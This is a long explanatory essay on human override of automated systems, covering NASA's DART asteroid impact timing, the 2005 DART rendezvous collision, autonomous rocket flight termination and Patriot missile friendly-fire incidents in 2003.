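Of the 30 minutes, thrusting takes about 26 and the signal's round trip about 1.3. That leaves less than three minutes to process the image, understand it, decide and prepare the command, so either the half-hour figure was approximate or the team expected to have its commands ready in advance.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

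- The thrust is constant and points exactly sideways. Any pause or error in direction makes the manoeuvre take longer.
- The asteroids appear their full 1,180 metres apart from DART's direction. If one were partly in front of the other, DART would have less far to move.
- Thrusting continues until impact. Stopping two and a half minutes early, as DART did, adds only about seven seconds, because thrust that late hardly changes the arrival point.

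Flight data provide a check on the acceleration given in APL's feature. Bellerose and colleagues saw a change of nearly 45 centimetres per second in the radio signal from the main manoeuvre towards Dimorphos. Chen and colleagues report that the first burn lasted 10 minutes and 25 seconds. If these figures describe the same burn, DART's average acceleration was about three-quarters of APL's figure, and moving 1,180 metres would have taken about 30 minutes. The true acceleration may have been higher, since the frequency of a radio signal shows only motion towards or away from Earth. Either way, the thrusters needed most or all of the half hour.

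With instantaneous radio signals, the limit would have moved from 30 minutes before impact to a little under 29. With the actual signal delay but thrusters ten times as strong, DART could have moved 1,180 metres in about eight minutes, and the limit would have moved to around 12 minutes before impact.

Smaller errors take less time to correct, so they could have been corrected later in the approach. The next table shows the latest image that could have prompted a successful correction for each error, allowing 84 seconds for light time and image processing.

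| Error | Thrust needed | Latest image if people respond instantly | Latest image if people take five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,180 m (course for the wrong asteroid) | 26 min | 27 min before impact | 32 min before impact |
| 300 m (about the false miss that the heater fault could have produced) | 13 min | 14 min | 19 min |
| 75 m (course for the edge of Dimorphos instead of its centre) | 6.5 min | 8 min | 13 min |

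By this estimate, people could still have corrected a 300-metre error 20 minutes before impact, well after the official limit. But they would have had only about five minutes to work out that the error was real. A single early limit makes sense if the team doubted that it could judge whether an error was real better than the software, which was averaging hundreds of images.

The radio delay also matters more as the errors get smaller. If people take five minutes, the 76 seconds of signal travel are about 4 percent of the total time for the largest error in the table and 10 percent for the smallest. A delay of more than a minute was a serious obstacle to the small corrections that SMART Nav was still making a few minutes before impact. The usual explanation for DART's autonomy is right about this final stage but much less convincing for the choice of asteroid, which people had time to reverse.

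### What people settled beforehand

People made the most important decision, what to hit, years before launch. The mission's first formal requirement was to hit the smaller asteroid of the pair, and SMART Nav could not change it. NASA chose that asteroid because telescopes on Earth could measure how a collision changed its orbit. The engineers also fixed the algorithm's settings, including the brightness threshold and when manoeuvring had to end.

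The navigators still had a lot of work to do on DART's course in the final weeks. They had to deliver the spacecraft to SMART Nav with an uncertainty of less than 15 kilometres (one standard deviation), about 13 times the distance between the asteroids. Nineteen days before impact, they corrected its aim by nearly 110 kilometres. Over the next few days, Bellerose and colleagues watched DART drift away from its target again.

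The drift probably came from the thrusters. Many spacecraft turn with reaction wheels, which are spinning wheels that need no fuel. DART had none, so it fired thrusters whenever it turned or held its camera steady. The thrusters were not perfectly balanced, so each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. In the last month, DART was nearly always taking or sending pictures, which required accurate pointing and therefore more firings.

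The next correction had to move the aim by 135 kilometres, more than the one before. Shortly before the navigators calculated it, APL's engineers changed the control software so that it responded to pointing errors with a slight lag and fired the thrusters less often. They needed several tries to get the change past the spacecraft's software checks. The drift then fell to about a tenth of its earlier level.

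To improve the spacecraft's aim, the DART team also cancelled a 12-hour series of scientific brightness measurements planned for three days before impact. Holding the camera steady for that long would have required constant thrusting.

The last correction from the ground shifted the aim by about 3.5 kilometres. According to Adams and colleagues, tracking afterwards put the remaining uncertainty at 210 by 60 metres (three standard deviations), well within the outline of Didymos. If SMART Nav had done nothing, DART would probably have hit Didymos, the larger asteroid.

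This course was DART's fallback state. Unlike many machines, DART could not stop when something went wrong. Like other spacecraft, it had a "safe mode", in which it would suspend its work and wait for instructions, but in the last hour it would have kept moving towards the asteroids at six kilometres per second while it waited. The navigators could choose only where it would go if nobody steered it. Hitting Didymos would have failed the mission's main requirement, but a course for Didymos left SMART Nav only a small correction to make.

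The team also had a plan in case DART missed. Adams told reporters that they would save its data, preserve the remaining fuel and look for other asteroids it could hit, according to Gizmodo. They had also prepared a second attempt at Didymos about two and a half years later, using DART's experimental ion engine. The ordinary thrusters were too weak for that. In the early design study, Atchison and colleagues estimated that a second attempt would require a change in speed of about 466 metres per second, though for a different trajectory. DART's ordinary fuel was enough for a change of about 55 metres per second. The ion engine might not have been available either, because a fault in the power system had led the team to stop using it after a brief test.

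### Two missions with longer delays

Two other asteroid missions show that people's control over a spacecraft depends less on its distance, and the radio delay that comes with it, than on how fast the situation changes and whether the spacecraft can safely back away.

NASA's OSIRIS-REx was about 334 million kilometres from Earth when it collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020. A signal took 18.5 minutes each way, about 29 times as long as for DART. The spacecraft had to touch down in an area 16 metres wide, surrounded by boulders. As it descended, its software compared camera images with a stored catalogue of surface features and used the match to predict where it would land.

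People had also given the spacecraft a hazard map marking where touchdown would be dangerous. If the predicted touchdown point fell in one of those places, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and back away at a height of about five metres. At its descent speed of around 10 centimetres per second, it would be some 50 seconds from contact at that height, while sending a question to Earth and getting an answer would have taken 37 minutes.

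OSIRIS-REx's hazard map was a preset limit. The spacecraft didn't need to abort, and it touched down within about a metre of its target. DART's engineers could not have used the same method because nobody had seen the surface of Dimorphos, whereas the OSIRIS-REx team had studied Bennu at close range for almost two years before drawing the map. OSIRIS-REx could also back away and try again, since it carried enough gas for three sampling attempts, but DART had only one attempt and no way to brake.

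ESA's Hera, the spacecraft that found the crater on Dimorphos, was about 193.5 million kilometres from Earth in November 2026, and signals took nearly 11 minutes each way. But Hera flies alongside the two asteroids instead of racing towards them, so its controllers did not have to hand over everything at a fixed moment. ESA could introduce autonomy in stages and check each stage before allowing the next. After tests in flight, ESA brought full autonomy forward by months.

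Hera's delay was about 17 times as long as DART's, but people could wait for test results before deciding how far to trust the software. DART's engineers had used ten months of flight in much the same way, testing the software on Jupiter's moons and repeatedly changing its settings. But they could not test the complete approach in advance, and once it began they had only a few hours to change their minds.

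## The 2005 DART spacecraft, which could not receive commands

Seventeen years before DART hit Dimorphos, NASA launched an unrelated spacecraft with the same initials, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology. It was meant to approach MUBLCOM, a small communications satellite orbiting about 760 kilometres above Earth, and manoeuvre around it without touching it. On 15 April 2005, less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, it ran into the satellite.

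At that height, a radio signal takes at most about a hundredth of a second to reach a ground station. People on the ground still could not intervene, because the 2005 DART had no way to receive commands. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, published in May 2006, describes this as "philosophically consistent" with the aim of demonstrating autonomy.

The spacecraft carried a radio receiver only to pick up position data from the MUBLCOM satellite, according to Rumford's *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) Project Summary* (2003). Its transmitters sent measurements to the ground, so operators could monitor the spacecraft but not control it. In their place, onboard software called the "mission manager" could skip events, reorder them or make the spacecraft back away from the satellite, as NASA's *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology Press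 Kit* (2005) explains.

### A speed error that came back every three minutes

The 2005 DART navigated to the MUBLCOM satellite by comparing its own GPS position with the satellite's. Like SMART Nav, its software kept a running estimate and corrected it with new measurements. If the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the GPS receiver's readings of position and speed.

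The receiver's speed readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, enough to shift the estimated position by 108 metres in three minutes if left uncorrected. The estimate drifted away from the measured position until the software reset itself, which brought back the same wrong speed. NASA reports that these resets happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

The software should have corrected the speed between resets, but its gain was too low. As in SMART Nav's filter, the gain determines how far each new measurement moves the estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the software removes a fixed share of its speed error every second and resets when its position error reaches 100 metres. If it removes 2 percent per second, the position error levels off at about 30 metres, so the software never resets. If it removes only 0.2 percent, the position error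 reaches 100 metres after about 200 seconds, and the reset restores the full speed error. Engineers had lowered DART's actual gain shortly before launch, and the investigators found that the original setting would have broken the cycle.

Each wrong estimate made the spacecraft fire its thrusters to correct course errors that did not exist. Operators noticed navigation irregularities before the close approach began. When the spacecraft left its waiting orbit, 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 kilometres below it, the operators saw that it was using far too much fuel and that the mission would probably end early. The press kit lists that departure as scheduled for 7 hours and 56 minutes after launch, about three hours before the collision.

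### Steering without a reliable distance

For the last few hundred metres, the spacecraft had a video sensor that shone lasers at reflectors on the MUBLCOM satellite. At first the sensor measured only the direction to the satellite. Ruth and Tracy's *Video-Guidance Design for the DART Rendezvous Mission* explains that the sensor could switch, closer in, to a mode that also measured distance, much more accurately than GPS could.

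To trigger the switch, the spacecraft had to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. A simpler condition, such as a calculated distance below 200 metres, would have been harder to miss.

The sensor therefore continued to supply directions without distances. The 2005 DART needed both because it had to stop short of its target. Directions alone suit a spacecraft that has to hit its target, as in the 2022 mission. The directions became more accurate as the 2005 spacecraft approached, so it lined up with MUBLCOM while its software still had the distance wrong. The plan allowed about 51 minutes for the 800 metres leading to the switching point, an average of 0.26 metres per second. At impact the spacecraft was closing at 1.5 metres per second, nearly six times that average.

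The bump changed MUBLCOM's orbit by between 5.5 and 9.5 kilometres, according to FlightGlobal, but the satellite resumed operating after an automatic reset. Just under four minutes after the bump, the 2005 DART calculated that it was almost out of fuel and began its retirement manoeuvres. It still had about 30 percent of its fuel, but the software had overestimated how fast the spacecraft was using it.

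Nobody on the ground knew about the collision at the time. Space.com's *Fender Bender* reported that six days after launch, the president of Orbital Sciences, which built both spacecraft, told analysts that the 2005 DART might have hit MUBLCOM.

### Collision avoidance that used the same data

To prevent collisions, the 2005 DART's software drew "keep out spheres" around MUBLCOM and was supposed to move the spacecraft away if it came too close. But the software calculated the spheres and the spacecraft's position from the same navigation data that guided the approach. At the moment of impact, those data put the spacecraft 130 metres from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 metres per second.

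The safeguard activated 83 seconds before the collision, which should have been enough time for the thrusters to move the spacecraft clear of the satellite. The spacecraft weighed about 363 kilograms at launch, and each of its 16 small thrusters pushed with a force of 3.6 newtons. Firing one thruster sideways for 83 seconds would have moved the spacecraft about 34 metres. But the software lacked the correct position and speed it needed to plan an effective manoeuvre.

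An independent monitor is an automatic check that can stop a system without relying on that system's data or judgement. The investigation board wanted future spacecraft of the same type to have something close to this, a way of sensing collisions that was completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

Some of the equipment for such a check was already on board. Rumford describes a second GPS receiver, which was there in case the main one failed. The main receiver never stopped working but gave slightly wrong speeds.

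The video sensor also recorded separate spots of light from MUBLCOM's reflectors, which spread apart in the image as the spacecraft got closer. Howard and Bryan's *DART AVGS Performance* reports that engineers used the spacing of these spots after the mission to reconstruct the approach and calculate an impact speed of about 1.4 metres per second. Doing this in flight would have been harder because the camera's long exposures merged the main reflectors into a single blob, and engineers could measure spacing only in images taken after other reflectors came into view.

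Orbital Express, a 2007 mission by the US military research agency DARPA, suggests that a safeguard can sometimes use the same data as the system it guards. The mission's two satellites, ASTRO and NextSat, were flying 10 metres apart when ASTRO's sensor computer failed. Onboard fault protection immediately moved ASTRO towards a holding point 120 metres away, according to a DARPA statement quoted by Cowing (2007) in *DARPA's Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly*. Spaceflight Now reported that the loss of navigation data had triggered the move. The safeguard didn't need a separate measurement of the distance, because software can easily detect that data have stopped arriving.

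Wrong data are much harder for a system to detect on its own when they look plausible, which is why independent checks matter. Still, the 2005 DART's software was resetting itself about 20 times an hour, which was a strong warning sign. A preset limit on resets could have cancelled the approach without any new sensor.

A second sensor may not provide an independent check either. Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, points out that spacecraft often carry several computers running the same software, so one fault would normally affect all of them. If the 2005 DART had processed a second sensor's data with the same faulty calculations, both could have produced the same wrong result. Rocket engineers avoid this by putting some safeguards on separate hardware.

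### How the errors got past the tests

Scott Croomes, the NASA engineer who chaired the investigation board, told reporters that the mission "almost worked" and that the mishap had no single cause (SpaceNews, 2006). The board concluded that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented it.

The receiver's speed error was a known bug, but the team never installed the fix. A poorly documented change had made the software use the receiver's speed readings after each reset, but most of the team thought the software did not use them at all. The people testing the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the error, and the people building the simulator assumed the receiver measured speed perfectly.

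The team had run thousands of simulated scenarios, according to the press kit, but the simulations relied on the same assumption. In 2003, Rumford had called the design "exceptionally tolerant" of severe errors and navigation outages. An outage is a different fault from a receiver that keeps working but is slightly wrong. The board criticised the team's failure analysis for the same gap, since it covered components that stopped working completely but not components that worked badly.

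Engineers lowered the gain after fixing an error in the simulator. They had left out a unit conversion in one of its models and found the mistake only after most of the tests with real hardware. Once they corrected it, a lower gain appeared to improve the close approach in simulations. With launch near, they changed the setting without testing it properly on the flight hardware and software, a decision the board blamed on schedule pressure.

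It also found problems with how the organisations worked together. The design team lacked experience and rejected advice from experts. Croomes said export rules had made it hard for Orbital Sciences to talk freely to the British company that made the GPS receiver. The project began as a cheap, high-risk experiment, proposed at $47 million. It eventually cost $110 million and became a prominent part of NASA's exploration plans, but its managers did not reduce the risks to match.

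NASA accepted much of this but disagreed with the board about the contract. It had bought the mission under a research contract that set broad requirements and left most design decisions to the company. The board wanted NASA to use such contracts only for the initial concept of complex, high-priority missions, and then to control the detailed design itself. NASA's exploration directorate replied that these contracts were still suitable for flight experiments, given proper peer review and management.

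NASA's safety office, by contrast, argued that the team had failed to follow existing NASA engineering standards and that the board had not dealt adequately with the software reused from the Pegasus rocket. That software mostly ran a timed sequence of fixed commands, which works for a launch but is poorly suited to unexpected events in orbit.

### A choice that delay does not explain

Radio delay cannot explain why the 2005 DART had no override. The 2022 mission kept one despite a far longer delay.

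Gaps in radio contact are a better candidate. The press kit lists ground stations in Alaska, Norway and Antarctica for receiving data. A spacecraft at that height stays above one station's horizon for at most about 15 minutes, so operators may have had to wait roughly half an hour between contacts. They could have shortened those gaps with NASA's relay satellites, which the press kit also mentions. Even with the gaps, they had about three hours between seeing the excessive fuel use and the collision.

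NASA's summary gives only the philosophical reason, though cost may also have played a part in this low-budget project. The philosophical reason is weak, because a spacecraft demonstrates autonomy just as convincingly when people can intervene but send no commands.

Orbital Express worked this way. *Getting in Your Space* (Reesman and Rogers, 2018) describes how its planners divided each activity into steps and marked points where the spacecraft could stop and wait for approval. Operators chose which of these points to enforce. The planners defined seven levels of autonomy, from approval of every action to several sequences in a row without approval, so they could give the spacecraft more freedom as it proved reliable.

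The public summary of the 2005 mishap recommends better testing, management and onboard safeguards, but not command links for future missions. The board may have thought it acceptable for a spacecraft with better software to have no override, or it may have thought the need for one was too obvious to mention.

### What a command link could have changed

With a command link, operators would have had several possible responses during those three hours.

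| Command | What operators needed to know | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Retire early | That the approach was unsafe | No collision, but no close-range tests |
| Stop a kilometre or more away | That the navigation was unreliable | More time, though the resets would have gone on wasting fuel |
| Restore the original gain | Why the software kept resetting | Possibly a successful mission |

Early retirement would have been the easiest override to add, because the spacecraft already had a sequence for leaving early and operators would have needed only a command to start it. The sequence began with a three-second sideways burn of the main engines and a five-minute wait.

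However, they might not have sent it. The evidence they had pointed to a fuel shortage, so they might well have let the approach continue to get at least some close-range data before the fuel ran out. The position data from the spacecraft contained the same errors that misled its collision avoidance, so people would have needed a separate source of information to see the collision coming. Rumford's design included a camera that could send live pictures to the ground, but the team intended to use them afterwards to check the video sensor.

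Saving the whole mission would have been much harder. The board took four and a half months to explain the failure, and the 2005 DART had no solar panels, only batteries for a mission of about a day. The receiver's speed error was a known bug, though, so someone familiar with it might have found the cause sooner.

Orbital Express gives some idea of how much a ground team can do with more time. After an early problem with ASTRO's momentum wheel, controllers kept the mission going until they could send a software fix, SpaceNews reported. After the sensor computer failed in May, errors in ASTRO's navigation built up, and Reesman and Rogers credit the ground team with preventing a collision. The satellites drifted nearly four miles apart before controllers brought them back together, according to Spaceflight Now. The recovery took days, and the 2005 DART did not have that much time.

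A command link would have given the operators a good chance of preventing the collision, provided they had agreed beforehand to call off the approach if fuel use or navigation errors passed a set level. Software on the spacecraft could have enforced the same rule without a link.

Parts of the story remain unclear. NASA withheld the board's 70-page report because of export rules, and Croomes said the ten-page public summary left out technical details of the navigation system. NASA Watch later pointed to a much longer document on the website of NASA's engineering safety centre, which it believed was the full report or close to it.

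The summary does not explain what caused the first reset, what the spacecraft did in the 83 seconds after its collision avoidance activated, or why the final speed error was so large. The software calculated that the spacecraft was retreating at 0.3 metres per second when it was approaching at 1.5. The difference of 1.8 metres per second was three times the receiver's error. The summary also does not say who decided against a command receiver, or whether anyone weighed that decision against the risk to a working satellite.

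## Automatic destruct systems on rockets

Most large rockets carry a system that can destroy them in flight, so that a stray rocket comes down in an empty area instead of on a town. For decades, a person on the ground decided when to use it. At the main American launch sites, a small box on the rocket now triggers the system automatically, and the people on the ground only watch. Engineers have thus automated the kind of override that DART's engineers left to people when they automated the spacecraft's steering.

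### An officer with a key

Range safety is the work of protecting the public from rocket launches. On a traditional launch, an officer watches the flight on a console and sends a radio command if the rocket strays. "They would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket," Colonel Pat Youngson, chief of safety for the Space Force unit at Cape Canaveral, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*.

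The officer mainly follows the rocket's instantaneous impact point, the place where it would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. This matters more than the rocket's position, because a rocket high above the sea may already be moving fast enough to reach a city. Before launch, analysts map the lines that the impact point must not cross.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its guidance on when to end a flight, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), measures the delay from the moment a rocket breaks a rule until the impact point stops moving or the thrust reaches zero. The delay therefore includes the time the rocket takes to break up or shut down.

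| Part of the delay | With an officer | With a system on the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring position and speed | Radar, cameras or sensors on the rocket | Sensors on the rocket |
| Delivering the data | By radio, then usually under 0.25 seconds to the screen | Over a cable |
| Deciding | Usually the longest part, and the least predictable | A short calculation |
| Sending the command | By radio | Over a cable |
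| Ending the flight | Depends on the rocket | Depends on the rocket |

The 0.25 seconds comes from the launch safety instruction of Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the US Space Force that runs the two main American ranges, in Florida and California. According to the FAA, officers react more slowly if the rocket looked healthy until it failed or if they have to confirm the problem with several tracking sources. Some officers train to send the command before the rocket reaches the line, which makes their delay negative.

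### What a few seconds cost in distance

Suppose a fault makes a rocket accelerate sideways. On a flat Earth without air, which is close enough for a rough estimate,

speed of the impact point = sideways acceleration × time the rocket would take to fall

If the rocket accelerates at 10 metres per second squared and would take 200 seconds to fall, its impact point moves at 2 kilometres per second. The impact point travels 10 kilometres past the line before it stops if the total delay is five seconds, and 2 kilometres if the delay is one second.

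The line must therefore be far enough from the coast to allow for the delay, and far enough from the planned route that the system does not destroy a healthy rocket for a small deviation. If there isn't room for both margins, the rocket has to fly farther out to sea, or the operator has to show that the risk to people on land is acceptable.

NASA's 2019 slides *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* estimate that removing the officer saves three to five seconds, which allows wider boundaries. In the slides' example, the gain is 6 to 10 kilometres.

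### The box that replaced the officer

The unit in NASA's slides weighs less than three pounds and normally uses less than seven watts. It gets the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Redundant processors compare the data with rules that engineers loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit fires explosives or cuts the thrust.

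NASA describes the system as independent and self-contained, so it can work even when the vehicle's own guidance is wrong, unlike the collision avoidance on the 2005 DART spacecraft.

The destruct systems are less independent of each other. In a bulletin on rockets that carry people, NASA reports that the Space Force had approved only one automatic destruct system, which several types of rocket used or planned to use. A mistake in its software could affect all of those rockets.

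NASA set up a development team in 2000, and the Department of Defense joined two years later. According to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a prototype flew on a small two-stage rocket in New Mexico on 5 April 2006. By mid-2019, four of Rocket Lab's Electron rockets had carried the newer system in "shadow mode", in which it runs during a real flight but cannot destroy the rocket. Rocket Lab planned one more such flight before relying on the system. Space Coast Daily's *NASA Releases Autonomous Flight Termination Unit Software to Launch Industry* (2022) reported that NASA released its own version of the software to launch companies in January 2022 for use at all US ranges.

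The Space Force then made the change compulsory. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a collection of documents for launch companies, gives 1 October 2025 as the deadline for users of both ranges to switch. The stated reasons for the requirement are resilience, cost and capacity, and do not include faster reactions. The older method needs radar sites, command transmitters and a room full of staff for each launch, and limits how often rockets can fly. The switch is therefore weak evidence that officers had been too slow to protect the public.

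The FAA's guidance also allows an officer, a pilot or an automatic system on the ground to end a flight.

### One rule, from the map to the explosion

To draw a boundary, analysts simulate the normal flight and then the fastest way the rocket could leave it, typically a guidance failure that turns the rocket as sharply as possible. For each moment of each failed flight, they work out the area where debris would fall if the rocket broke up. This area has to contain all the dangerous pieces with at least 97 percent confidence. Analysts then place the boundary so that a failing rocket would cross it early enough for the debris area to stay clear of people.

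Suppose the analysts put the line 30 kilometres from the shore, and the rocket from the earlier example turns towards land. The onboard system has a total delay of one second.

1. The sensors measure the rocket's position and velocity, and the software checks that the readings are valid and consistent.
2. The software calculates the impact point, which is 31 kilometres from the shore, so the flight continues.
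3. Half a second later, the impact point reaches the line. The next reading puts it on the wrong side, and the software sends the destruct command.
4. The rocket breaks up. By then the impact point has moved another 2 kilometres and is 28 kilometres from the shore.
5. If the debris spreads up to 10 kilometres from that point, the nearest piece lands 18 kilometres out.

This rule only just meets the FAA's recommendation to keep debris at least ten miles (16 kilometres) from the shore to protect local boats. An officer with a total delay of five seconds would have stopped the impact point 20 kilometres out, and some debris could have landed 10 kilometres from the shore. To meet the recommendation, the analysts would have had to move the line at least 6 kilometres farther out.

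Like the wire around the mower's flower bed, the rule works whatever caused the wrong turn.

If the tracking data stop, the system follows a different rule. It starts a countdown and destroys the rocket if the data have not returned by the time the countdown ends. The delay is there because the rocket may be flying perfectly well, and destroying it would then create a danger that did not exist before. Because the rocket may also be turning towards a town, analysts set the countdown's length in advance so that it runs out before the rocket could cross a boundary.

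A simple line would forbid flying over land, which some rockets must do to reach orbit. Analysts instead set a checkpoint that these rockets may pass only if they are on course and measurements such as thrust and tank pressure are normal. The FAA gives the example of a rocket launched from Virginia that crosses part of South America. If the last safe moment to destroy it is 230 seconds after launch and the delay is 2 seconds, the checkpoint should be at 228 seconds. This resembles approval, with software checking conditions that people set. But a rocket cannot wait for an answer as the mower did, so it is destroyed if it fails the check.

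The rules can also protect a rocket that appears to be malfunctioning but is not dangerous. In January 2018, an Ariane 5 rocket took off in the wrong direction. The FAA says such errors usually come from mistaken software input, and it recommends letting the rocket continue if the risk along the new path is acceptable. An officer who saw only that the rocket was off course might have been tempted to destroy it.

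### Who signs the rules, and who can still intervene

At the two Space Force ranges, the safety office writes the mission rules. The commander of the local launch unit, or an appointee, approves them for government and test launches and for commercial launches that use the office's services. For rockets with autonomous systems, the office turns the rules for government and test launches into data files for the rocket. Vandenberg's documents include test cases for checking these files before flight.

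A company applying for a commercial launch licence has to describe every limit and rule, with the numbers that trigger it. It does not have to submit the analysis for every flight, because it can demonstrate its process on a representative mission and reuse that process for later ones. In those cases, the FAA checks the method more than each limit line.

People can still stop the launch until liftoff. According to Space Systems Command, a government representative must be able to monitor the autonomous system until then and have a voice link to the launch company to call a hold. In NASA's slides, people also remain responsible for checking that the right rules are loaded, the area is clear and the weather is acceptable.

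Under the instruction, people on the ground have no part in deciding whether to destroy the rocket during flight. They receive its data for awareness, reporting and emergency response, for which a delay of up to five seconds and a new reading every two and a half seconds should usually be enough. An officer with a destruct key, by contrast, gets ten readings a second. The slower display would be a poor basis for a live override, because the impact point in the example moves 10 kilometres in five seconds.

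The override in an automatic destruct system is a preset limit that an independent monitor enforces. People on the ground could have kept a second destruct command for emergencies, but this would have required many of the transmitters, displays and trained staff that the ranges wanted to retire.

### Starship's slow destruction

Automating the decision to destroy a rocket does not make the destruction faster. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time from Boca Chica, Texas. The rocket left its expected path. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) wrote that the autonomous system issued a destruct command and that Starship broke up "after an unexpected delay".

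Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the system took nearly a minute to blow up the rocket, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune describes a delay in the command itself, but according to the FAA's letter, the software had already issued the command and the rocket stayed in one piece for a time afterward. The letter doesn't give a physical cause for the delay.

A minute is about thirty times the two-second delay in the FAA's checkpoint example. If the engines had kept pushing the rocket steadily towards land, as in the boundary example, the impact point could have moved more than 100 kilometres in that time, making the 30-kilometre line useless even though the software had sent its command at the right moment. Starship's impact point may have moved much less, depending on how much thrust remained and the direction of that thrust.

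The FAA had already included this part of the delay in its guidance and asked operators to measure each part to a tenth of a second. It also recommended testing the system to find the delays. A test that ends when the software sends the right signal would miss a fault like Starship's. Engineers also have to know how long the rocket takes to break up after the charges fire, which is harder to test on a rocket that has never flown.

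SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the destruct system. Starship's licence covered only one launch. Before the next one, SpaceX had to apply to change the licence and show that it had carried out the corrective actions that affected public safety. SpaceNews reported that the company said it had made the destruct system more reliable.

### Taking the person out of a grave decision

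Destroying a rocket can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and scatters debris over a wide area, so it seems wrong to leave the decision to a machine that cannot weigh the consequences. A person may also notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. In its instruction, Space Systems Command asks officers to use "sound judgment" and provides for destroying a rocket that is flying erratically even if it has not crossed a line. The FAA calls this an important precaution against failures nobody has foreseen. An onboard system cannot apply it because software cannot measure whether a flight is "obviously erratic".

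With an automatic system, people still make the decision, but they make it in advance and under better conditions. An officer has a few seconds and mostly carries out rules written earlier. The people who write those rules can simulate thousands of failures, disagree about them and ask for another analysis before a named commander signs. The FAA considers numerical rules "far more reliable" than an officer's judgement of erratic flight, both for protecting the public and for avoiding the loss of a good rocket. Engineers can turn part of that judgement into measurements, such as how fast the rocket is spinning or whether its impact point has stopped advancing.

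This reply is convincing for most launches. Some unforeseen failures will not trigger the numerical limits on erratic flight, but they endanger the public mainly by sending the rocket somewhere it should not go, and the impact point shows this whatever the cause. A failure could also disable the destruct system before it can act. The FAA therefore requires rules that end the flight before conditions such as vibration become too severe for the system to survive.

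Automatic destruct works because a few measurements capture most of the danger. Position and velocity are enough to calculate an impact point, and the FAA says that three types of limit are often sufficient: a maximum altitude, a minimum altitude and a line on the map. Two engineers with the same data will also agree on whether the rocket has crossed a limit. Designers of monitors for AI agents would have to find comparable measurements and limits.

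The fallback state also has to be acceptable. Falling wreckage usually harms nobody over open sea, but destroying a failing rocket over a populated area may be worse than letting it fly on. The FAA forbids limits that would raise the overall risk to the public in this way. Operators normally switch the system off shortly before the rocket reaches orbit, because an accidental explosion in orbit would leave debris circling the Earth.

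On a crewed flight, an automatic destruct system could kill the crew. For these flights, NASA wants designers to consider delaying the destruction so that the crew can escape, and to assess whether people need to be able to command or override the system during launch.

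## Patriot missile crews in 2003, with seconds to refuse

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at what appeared to be eleven enemy missiles. Nine were enemy missiles, but the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and shooting them down killed three airmen. The Patriot crews could stop each shot, unlike the staff who now monitor rockets with automatic destruct systems.

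### How a Patriot battery comes to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the steps that lead to a launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

1. The radar detects an object, and software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
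2. The crew adds what it knows from elsewhere, such as where friendly aircraft are flying.
3. The crew applies the rules of engagement, which set out when it may fire.
4. The battery launches an interceptor, which an operator can still abort in flight.

The classification depends partly on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would send one.

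In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left too little time for people to handle every step. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

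### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, which seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

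The symbol was wrong because the criteria in the software were too broad. They covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado sent no IFF reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started and found nothing wrong. The airmen had a procedure for flying with broken IFF, but they could not follow it without knowing theirs was broken. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power.

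The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

The ministry says that the crew launched the missile but does not say which firing mode the system was in. Hawley's account implies automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic". Refusing would have meant withholding permission in semi-automatic mode or halting the engagement in automatic mode, and in either case the crew needed a reason to disbelieve the symbol.

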